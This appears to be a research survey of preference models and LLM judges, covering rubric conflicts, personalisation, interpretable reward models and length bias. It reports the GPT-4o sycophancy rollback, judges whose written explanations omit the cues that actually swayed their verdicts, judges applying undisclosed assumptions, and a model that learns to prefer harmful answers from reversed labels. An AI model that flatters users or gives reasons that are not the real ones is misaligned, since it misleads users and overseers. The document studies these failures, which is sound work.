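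Pan and colleagues examined what happens when a rubric doesn't say how to resolve such conflicts. In one of their examples, somebody asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two options and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one option in at most 12 words. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its two qualities have weights of 0.35 each and B's have weights of 0.15 each, and B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped. A rubric that lists the four qualities without weighting them doesn't determine which answer is better.

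Six open-weight judges were given the exact result for each criterion and told not to pick a winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion. With reasoning switched off, the judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In all 577 cases where a judge's choice stayed the same after the answers swapped places, it chose the answer that won on more criteria, a rule the prompt had explicitly banned. With reasoning switched on, three judges broke the instruction only twice in 9,720 judgements on a similar test.

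Newer models can therefore follow a complete rule very well, but they may still fill gaps in an incomplete one. GPT-6.1-sol, a leading reasoning model, read the answers themselves and never picked a winner in 400 conflicts when the prompt told it not to. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it picked a winner in 176 of them, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption it had used. The prompts also asked for different output formats, which may explain some of the difference. Many applications need a winner, but if the judge doesn't state its assumption, the user can't tell which priority it applied or correct it.

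Even with a complete rule, the judge must decide how well each answer meets each criterion. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on MultiPref pairs where four people agreed that each answer had an advantage, and again told it not to pick a winner in such cases. It picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgements. Each time, it had followed the rule correctly but, unlike the four people, had judged that only one answer had an advantage. A more precise statement of the user's priorities would not have changed these verdicts.

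## Can a preference model learn one person's preferences from a few examples?

Suppose 60% of people want the short necklace answer and 40% want the long one. A preference model trained on everyone's choices fits them best when it scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. That gap describes the population correctly, but a policy that maximises the score gives everybody the short answer. A KL penalty changes little. If the starting policy writes both answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty still writes the short one 98% of the time.

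Writing each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it would match the reader's taste only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for always writing the short one. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) make the same argument with a 51–49 split in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Choosing an answer after learning something about the person asking could satisfy everyone in this example. Users could state what they want, but comparing a few pairs of answers is easier because people often can't say why they prefer one answer to another.

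### What a single score does with hidden differences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who is choosing. They prove that if people compare all pairs of answers equally often and the data is unlimited, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

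Every comparison counts as one vote, however strongly the person feels. In an example from the paper, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 point to the rest, the average benefit is 1.2 points. But 80% of the votes go against the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

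The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. If we add a third necklace answer that is long and rambling, people who want brevity put it last, and people who want detail put it between the other two.

| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to long | Preferred to rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

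The long answer now gets the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer the short one. Annotators could also exploit the rule. If everyone who wants brevity falsely claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's average would drop to 40% and the short one would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to rank answers by average benefit, so no training method can fully solve this problem.

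Their partial remedy is to have the model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution is a sign that people disagree about the answer or judged it by different criteria. This is aleatoric uncertainty, so more comparisons won't reduce it. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32% when they ranked answers by average score, but for only 13% when they ranked them by the low end of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

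In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detecting hidden context as the method's main use. A developer who finds wide distributions can look at the data more closely and record what was missing. But the distribution is the same for every user, so the model can't use it to determine which side of a disagreement a particular user is on.

### Three ways to add the user

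**A hidden user variable.** Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads a few of a person's comparisons and summarises them as a list of numbers, z. The preference model then scores each answer given z. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over z, and training minimises

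−log P(the person's choices given z) + KL(distribution of z, standard distribution)

The second term keeps the encoder from inferring too much from a few choices. The only information about people that the training data needs is which comparisons came from the same person. For a new user, the encoder needs answers to two to eight survey questions and no further training. A later variant, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reduces the influence of z when the user's choices give only a weak signal.

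**Shared features with personal weights.** Barreto and colleagues proposed this design at about the same time as Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. The score that user u gives an answer is

score = w₁(u) × f₁(answer) + w₂(u) × f₂(answer) + …

The features f are the same for everyone, but each user has their own weights w. This resembles the weighted attributes of *HelpSteer2*, except that the model learns both the features and the weights from choices, so nobody has to name or set them. Suppose the short necklace answer has features (3, 1) and the long one (1, 2). A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 scores them 2.6 and 1.2, which gives an 80% probability that the user prefers the short answer. With the weights swapped, the scores are 1.4 and 1.8, and the probability is 40%.

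For a new user, the features stay frozen and only the weights are fitted, using ordinary logistic regression, which is easy to solve reliably. Barreto and colleagues adapted their model with 10 to 30 comparisons, and Shenfeld and colleagues adapted theirs with 10 to 20. Shenfeld and colleagues used active learning, choosing each question by how much the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights affected the predicted answer. With 15 questions chosen this way, their model did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

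The features have to come from many people. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. Roughly, the gap shrinks with

√((variation within each person / comparisons per person + variation between people) / number of people)

More comparisons from the same people reduce only the first term. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is therefore tightest when each comes from a different person. But learning one person's weights takes several comparisons from that person, so a developer has to balance the number of people against the number of comparisons from each.

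**In-context Bayesian inference.** *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* puts the example comparisons in the model's input and needs no separate encoder or weights. The model returns a utility and an amount of evidence for each answer, which together define a Beta distribution over the probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B. The difference in utilities sets the mean through the Bradley-Terry formula, and more total evidence makes the distribution narrower. With a mean of 73%, the standard deviation is 26 percentage points when the total evidence is 2 and 10 points when it is 20.

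During training, a penalty pulls the curve towards a flat one, but the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. The paper proves that, with this penalty, the ideal mean for a training pair is below 100%. At the penalty strength the paper mostly uses, the ideal mean is about 92% with one example and 99% with 16. But the ideal amount of evidence in this proof depends only on the number of examples. A narrow curve may therefore mean that the model has seen many examples, even if they provide little information about the pair in question.

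### Results with simulated users

Researchers often test these methods on simulated users because they can create as many comparisons and as much disagreement as they like. Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest one, and kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. A shared model scored 49.8%, about chance, because the two users gave opposite answers on every pair. The distributional model scored 49.6%, and the model with a hidden user variable scored 74.8%. With four simulated users, the hidden-variable model's lead over the shared model fell from 25 points to 8.

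Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 new users by mixing the scores of ten existing preference models. After nine comparisons per user, *LoRe* predicted 93.3% of the users' choices when their tastes were very diverse, compared with 86.4% for a shared model and 86.5% for the hidden-variable method. This test suits *LoRe* because each simulated user's preferences are a weighted sum of a few shared scores, as *LoRe* assumes.

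Barreto and colleagues made the same choice in their main experiments. Their users liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, the model predicted about 70% of new users' choices. Given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance. Language models might do better with real people, who seldom choose answers based on features like the number of adverbs.

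Retraining the final layer of an ordinary preference model for each user didn't help either. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a model trained without distinguishing between people doesn't learn the features needed to tell them apart. But *LoRe* builds its features from the frozen embeddings of an ordinary preference model and still works, so the problem may instead be that ten comparisons are too few to retrain a whole layer.

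Shenfeld and colleagues also compared personal weights with a text profile, using the PRISM dataset, in which about 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, rated the replies and wrote down how they would like a model to behave. They added preferences generated by a language model, because their method needs many users to judge the same pairs. Answers that followed a participant's own written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. Answers chosen with personal weights did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. But a language model played the participants and judged the answers, so this doesn't establish that the participants themselves would have preferred the answers chosen with personal weights.

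The in-context method has not been tested on individuals. Its examples came from the same benchmark category as the test pairs. On RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary preference model scored 70.2% with none. The method is more impressive when the examples contradict the usual standard. With reversed labels, it learned to choose the more harmful or dishonest answer up to 89% of the time, which no fixed model can do.

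### Results with real people

Bose and colleagues also used the original PRISM ratings, not simulated preferences. They trained on 643 participants and tested on another 643, with about four examples from each. They also ran a second test with 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 examples from each new person. PAL, one of the methods in the table, represents each person as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences.

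| Model | PRISM, people in training data | PRISM, new people | Reddit summaries, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preference model, unchanged | 58.8% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Shared model trained on this data | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| Hidden user variable | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 63.8% |
| *LoRe* | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

Only *LoRe* beat the shared model on new people. PAL did nearly as well as *LoRe* on people it had trained on, but lost most of its advantage on new people. *LoRe*'s 10-point lead on PRISM is surprisingly large for four examples per person, since 50 examples gave a lead of only 2.4 points on Reddit summaries. One reason may be that PRISM focuses on values and controversial subjects, which people probably disagree about more than the quality of summaries.

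*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested text profiles on real people's choices. Its method has a language model guess why a user made each choice and keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices. From these it writes a short description of the user, or persona, and it also picks the most informative past choices. A generative judge reads both before comparing new answers. The test used data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and kept only pairs on which several judges disagreed.

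| What the judge read about the user | Arena, 8B judge | Arena, 70B judge | PRISM, 8B judge | PRISM, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Notes on earlier conversations | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

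The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM, so many of these differences could be chance. The larger judge's improvement comes entirely from past choices, not the persona. Demographic details hardly help. The smaller judge gained more from personas when it used a persona-writing prompt tuned with the larger model, reaching 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM with past choices included. A hidden-variable model of the same size scored 54.9% and 58.2%, so neither approach was better on both datasets.

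A strong general preference model can outperform a personalized one. On the personal-criteria benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the hidden-variable method scored 67.3% on lifestyle questions and 67.0% on society and culture. A shared model fine-tuned for the comparison scored 57.5% and 60.9%. But an off-the-shelf preference model, InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters, scored 71.7% and 75.0% without any information about the user. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several choices. Their results show that a weak baseline can make a personal model look better than it is, more than they show how well personal models work in general.

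All of these tests measure how well a model predicts choices. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether people prefer the personalised answers. Each of 28 volunteers compared 15 pairs of answers so that the model could learn their weights, then compared 15 ordinary GPT-4o answers with versions adapted to those weights. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that the method can improve answers for real people, even though its features came from simulated users. It doesn't show how much of the improvement was personal, because some changes may have pleased nearly everyone. Giving volunteers answers adapted to somebody else's weights would have separated the two effects.

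### Knowing a preference and applying it

A personal model can fail because it misjudges what the user wants, or because it can't recognise an answer that fits. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) isolates the second problem by stating the preference in the prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a separate request for each answer, meant to fit only that answer. In a task that asks what armed robbery is, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

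Of 24 preference models, the best at ranking pairs was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, which ranked 70.0% correctly. It got 73% right in chat and safety but 66% in reasoning. When models had to pick the right answer out of four, the highest score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. A Qwen judge that scored each answer separately got 43.8% of pairs right overall. The benchmark counts a tie as an error, and a judge that uses a coarse scale produces many ties, so this low score doesn't mean the judge preferred the wrong answers.

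These preferences come from language models, not individuals, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks. Even so, the results suggest that guessing users' preferences more accurately won't be enough. *EVALUESTEER* supports this, since its judges also made mistakes when the user's preferences were in the prompt.

### Flattery, privacy and limits

The case for personal models is strongest for people whose preferences are outweighed by the majority's in a shared score, like the students who need to know about Pell Grants. But a model that learns what someone chooses will also learn the choices that don't benefit them. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes benefits that include greater autonomy and better service for people whom standard models neglect. The risks it describes include over-reliance, reinforced biases, polarisation and loss of privacy.

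Flattery is the risk with the clearest precedent. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users too much. The model also praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

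As far as OpenAI's account goes, the GPT-4o update did not use a personal preference model, and the ratings came from users in general. But the update optimised for approval, and personal models learn from the same kind of signal. They may also make flattery harder to notice. People spotted it in GPT-4o within days because so many of them saw the same behaviour. If a model flatters only the users who reward flattery, each of them may think the model has good judgement.

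Entrenched views are a similar problem. Suppose a user picks the answer that agrees with their politics in eight out of ten comparisons. They may like the tone of those answers or want to hear their own opinions repeated, and the model can't distinguish these motives from the choices alone. If it learns to repeat the user's opinions, its later answers will confirm what they already believe. Experiments on personal preference models have so far counted this as a success because they measure only whether the model predicts the next choice.

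Privacy depends partly on the design. A persona is a readable description of the user, who can check and correct it, but others can read it too. A list of weights is harder to read, but it may still reveal a person's values to anyone who has the model. Barreto and colleagues point out that learning a user's weights takes little computation, so it could happen locally while the shared features stay on a central system. Keeping the weights on the user's device would reduce the risk, but training the shared features still requires many people's choices, grouped by person.

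Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of limits. Some restrictions apply to everyone, for example because the law requires them. A provider can add its own, and users can adjust the model only within those limits. The limits have to come from outside the learned preferences because a model that adapts well to examples will also adapt to harmful ones, as the in-context method's success with reversed labels shows. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for safety and factual accuracy, and a developer could fix their weights for all users. But other features in the weighted sum could still outweigh them, so a requirement that no user may relax needs a veto.

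## Can a preference model be built so that its scores explain themselves?

Whether an explanation is good depends on who needs it. A developer wants to know what the model rewards in general, to fix errors before a policy exploits them. An auditor has to check claims about the model, for example that naming a nationality in the prompt doesn't change the score. Someone contesting an individual answer's score needs to know what changes to the answer would raise it.

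An explanation can be true and still be useless for that last purpose. If a system rejects a request for two reasons but its explanation names only one, fixing that one problem will still leave the request rejected. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three language models each rate 2,800 explanations of rejections that had several reasons. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5, and the ratings hardly separated useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model ranked a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time, and the worst did so 67% of the time.

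### Splitting the score into parts

The easiest preference model to read is a decision tree. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) used such trees to train agents in four simulated tasks. At each time step, the tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether a car is within 1.16 units of its goal, and the results lead to a fixed reward. An episode's score is the sum of these rewards. To build the tree, the algorithm estimates a score for each episode from comparisons between episodes, divides it equally among the time steps, then looks for tests that best separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones.

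Each tree needed about 600 labels, or roughly an hour of one person's time. When the labels came from a program with access to the true reward, in two tasks the agents did as well as agents trained on that reward, and in the other two they did slightly worse. With labels from 62 people, training still worked in two tasks but failed in the others.

In one of the failures, a car sometimes reached its goal and sometimes drove away from it. The tree showed that the car earned 0.61 per step for being close to the goal, but also 0.25 per step for facing away from it while staying in a narrow corridor. One episode that reached the goal earned about 63 points, and one in which the car spent all 200 steps driving the wrong way earned about 51, so a developer who saw only the totals would have thought both were successful. Bewley and Lecue traced the error to the training episodes. The car always started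 facing right, and it reached the goal most often when it only had to drive straight ahead, so the algorithm rewarded driving straight ahead as well as reaching the goal.

Bewley and Lecue did not compare the trees with neural preference models, so we don't know how much less accurate the trees are. A tree also needs a few measurable quantities to split on, and text has no ready-made ones.

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factual accuracy and level of detail, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They rescaled each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted people's choices. An answer's score is the weighted sum of its features.

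In one of the paper's examples, the question is what you can create with Java programming. The first answer explains that Java is a language for creating computer applications. The second is the single word "Robots". The table uses GPT-3.5's ratings for the five features the paper lists for this example.

| Feature | Weight | Java answer, rating | Java answer, points | "Robots", rating | "Robots", points |
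|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.297 | 0.509 | 0.125 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | 0.215 | −0.075 | −0.018 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.316 | −0.569 | −0.106 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.103 | 0.559 | 0.103 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 2.117 | 0.091 | −0.239 | −0.010 |
| **Total** | | | **1.022** | | **0.094** |

The lead of 0.928 corresponds to a 72% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Almost half of that lead comes from factual accuracy. The ratings differ even more on context, but that feature adds only 0.10 because its weight is so small. The other nine features would change the total somewhat, though none has a weight above 0.101.

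To test the method, Go and colleagues used each preference model to pick the best of 16 answers, then had Claude 2 compare that answer with a random one from the same 16.

| Preference model | Win rate, Anthropic's conversations | Win rate, forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Flan-T5 (3B) | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Compositional, same Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
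| Ordinary, trained on much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

With the same language model and comparisons, the compositional model was clearly better on conversations and about equal on forum questions. But a helpfulness rating alone gave 70.7% on conversations, and the other features added little, so most of the gain came from prompting a language model for ratings instead of fine-tuning it on a small dataset.

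The evidence on robustness is stronger. Go and colleagues used a gold preference model in place of people. They had each trained model pick the best of up to 256 answers, then checked whether the gold score rose with the trained model's score. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the compositional Flan-T5 model on both datasets, compared with 0.67 and 0.06 for the ordinary one. A model with only 14 weights to fit has less room to learn accidental patterns in the comparisons. The test used only best-of-n, so it doesn't show what flaws a policy would exploit during reinforcement learning.

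ArmoRM uses 19 named scores and weights them according to the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an ordinary preference model with 8 billion parameters and trained a new output layer on ratings from eight datasets. A small gating network uses the prompt to set weights that add up to 1, so safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in a maths problem. Most of the scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so the team subtracted from each a multiple of the verbosity score that removed the correlation on a reference dataset.

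ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the ordinary model it was built on scored 83.6. ArmoRM did 2.5 points worse on easy chat comparisons but more than 10 points better on both difficult chat and reasoning. But it also learned from more data, including ten sets of comparisons used to train the gate. Without an ordinary model trained on the same data, we can't tell how much the named objectives contributed.

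### Finding the parts inside the model

In all of these designs, somebody has to choose the parts in advance, but a sparse autoencoder learns them. This network converts a language model's internal values into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a preference model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary text, attached it halfway up a Llama model, and discarded the layers above. They then trained the remaining layers and one weight per feature on about 80,000 comparisons. In the largest version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any answer, and the score is

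score = sum over active features of (activation × weight)

GPT-4o named the features after reading the texts that activated them. "Harmful actions and advice", for example, has a negative weight.

This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model from 2024 with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features were useful. Zhang and colleagues did not train an ordinary preference model on the same shortened Llama, so their results don't show whether the design itself helps. *SparseRM* (2025) comes closer to this test by comparing a preference model trained on a Gemma model's sparse features with one trained on its raw internal values. The sparse version was at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate. *SparseRM* also argues that sparse features hold up better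 when a policy's answers differ from the training data.

Readable features therefore seem to reduce accuracy only slightly at this level. Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on far more comparisons, scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Neither experiment shows whether a sparse model could match that score.

### Do the names fit?

Separate named scores explain a preference model's judgement only if each one measures what its name describes. Nemotron-340B, for instance, scores correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues tested these scores on answers from RM-Bench and found that both worked as intended in simpler cases. But in maths and code, right and wrong answers received largely overlapping "correctness" scores. A developer who relied on the name would think that the model had checked whether the answer was right.

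The Java example has a similar problem. GPT-3.5 gave "Robots" a below-average rating for factual accuracy, although people do program robots in Java. It may have marked the answer down for being poor in general. The weights are also hard to interpret, because most of the features are positively correlated. Readability has a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings but −0.120 with Flan-T5's ratings of the same data, where the nearly identical feature "easy to understand" has a weight of 0.124. The two Flan-T5 weights almost cancel out, so the negative one isn't evidence that people dislike readable answers.

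Names for learned features can be even less precise. One SARM feature is called "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a stock offer to answer further questions. Another, named for numerical calculations, has a positive weight and is active on answers of 2,496 and 2,508 joules to what appears to be the same problem, at least one of which must be wrong. The feature seems to detect that an answer contains a calculation, which is a poor reason to reward it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) calls one of its two feature labels only suggestive and does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

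Even if ArmoRM's scores were accurately named, part of its decision would remain unexplained. The gate sets the weights on those scores, and the weights can decide which of two answers wins. A developer can read the weights but not why the gate set them that way, because the gate is an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that the layer at which ArmoRM's preference forms varies much more from pair to pair than in a single-score Skywork model. It attributes this to the gate, although the two models differ in other ways too.

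To check a feature's name, a developer can edit an answer and score it again. Zhang and colleagues instead edited the model, multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature. The scores of safe answers to risky prompts rose, and other scores hardly changed. In a weighted sum, changing a feature's weight only affects the scores of answers for which the feature is active, so this result shows that the feature is active mainly on safe answers to risky prompts, but not what in those answers activates it.

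*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a test that edits both answers. It adds the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation has the strongest support if both edits change the scores as predicted.

Comparing existing answers with and without a quality is less reliable, because long answers, for example, differ from short ones in more than length. *RATE* (2024), which estimates causal effects from imperfect rewrites, found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on several leading preference models than the simple comparison did. One of the models was designed to correct another's bias towards length. The improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

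### Does a written critique give the real reason?

A generative judge's critique is the easiest explanation for a user to read, and judges that write critiques can also be very accurate. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge that scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024. The critiques don't explain the whole gap, because the Qwen judge is also newer and larger. Its lead was very large in maths and code but only 5 points in chat, and it was 2 points behind in safety.

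The same team measured whether judges give the same reasons as human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, had the judge list five reasons, and counted how many of the expert's points were in the list. In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 checked the lengths and found three of the expert's four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer but found none of them, and praised the answer for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading. Across the test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. The best of 19 models found only about 40% of the points.

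Training can make this worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, the share of experts' points it found fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, the judge found 37% of the experts' points. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts the gain was 2 points, within the margin of error. The judge rewarded for both was also more accurate, by 2 points on RM-Bench and 6 on a second benchmark, so better verdicts alone might explain the better policy.

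Agreement with experts still doesn't prove that a judge used the reasons it wrote down. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt that has a second language model check whether each explanation supports its verdict. This can catch contradictions, but a judge that writes a good argument only after reaching its verdict will pass.

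Researchers can expose such rationalisation by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges compared answers that carried invented labels, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. Swapping the dates on creative writing shifted GPT-4o's verdicts towards the supposedly newer text by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4, but the explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that judges rarely acknowledged such cues, even when their verdicts changed sharply, so a user who contested one of these verdicts would be disputing reasons that hadn't decided it.

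Making the judge write more before its verdict doesn't necessarily help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small judges two paraphrases of the same summary, so there was no good reason to prefer either. False labels said which one came from a language model and which from older software, and the researchers then revealed the correct labels. They compared three ways of judging:

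| Method | Verdicts that changed after the correction | Explanations that echoed padding |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 76–85% | 30–55% |
| Reasoning through four criteria first | 76–82% | 48–70% |
| Quoting evidence first, then scoring only from those notes | 5–22% | 15–26% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Reasoning through criteria made the judges more likely to present the padding as a merit, perhaps because criteria such as completeness let them justify rewarding it. Fixing the evidence in advance worked much better. But that method was stable partly because its judges called 82% to 94% of the paraphrased pairs a tie. Judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did, so they had to choose on some other basis. Tapwal and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters and report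 no margins of error.

A more direct test would be to reverse the main criticism in a judge's critique, let the judge continue from the altered text, and see whether the verdict reverses too. Tapwal and colleagues changed only the labels and the style of the summaries. DeepSeek-GRM became less accurate without its written principles, which suggests that what a judge writes does influence its verdicts. But a user can't infer from an average drop in accuracy whether the critique of their own answer gives the real reason for its score.

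## What has been found by inspecting ordinary preference models?

Most preference models return a single score with no explanation. To learn what one rewards, researchers can vary its inputs, examine its internal values, or study the comparisons it learned from. These methods can all produce patterns that look meaningful but aren't. A pattern is more credible if editing an answer or the model changes the score as expected, and it matters more if correcting it leads to a better policy. Methods that can find unsuspected faults are especially valuable, because developers can usually test directly for faults they already suspect.

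### Length bias

Policies tend to write longer answers after reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this mainly to the preference models, whereas earlier researchers had largely attributed it to the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues trained a preference model on each of three datasets, used it to train a policy with 7 billion parameters, and compared its scores for answers of similar length from before and after training. If a policy has only learned to write more, its scores rise overall but not among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to general questions, only 2% of the rise in scores remained when answers of similar length were compared.

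They then replaced the preference model with a rule that considers only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The WebGPT target is 156 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an answer of that length scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5. The win rates in the table are against the starting policy, with language models judging in place of humans.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Synthetic conversations |
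|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain that remained at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained with the preference model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained with the length rule | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length rule did about as well as the preference models. The judges' liking for long answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained with the length rule won with answers averaging only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptively. Some of the extra length was probably useful, so a preference model isn't always wrong to reward it.

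One way to reduce a preference model's bias towards long answers is to remove comparisons from its training data until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange, this reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judges preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. But when the training data was instead changed by adding pairs in which one answer belonged to a different question, the judges preferred the new policy's answers 58% of the time, though they were as long as before. The improvement may therefore have little to do with length.

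Balancing didn't work on the other two datasets. On the synthetic conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 and the policy got worse. On WebGPT, the preference model's accuracy dropped to 53%, close to chance. Singhal and colleagues found that the models were unsure about most training pairs and confident mainly where the longer answer had won. The models' most confident errors were mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer was better. A few easy pairs may therefore have taught the models to rely on length.

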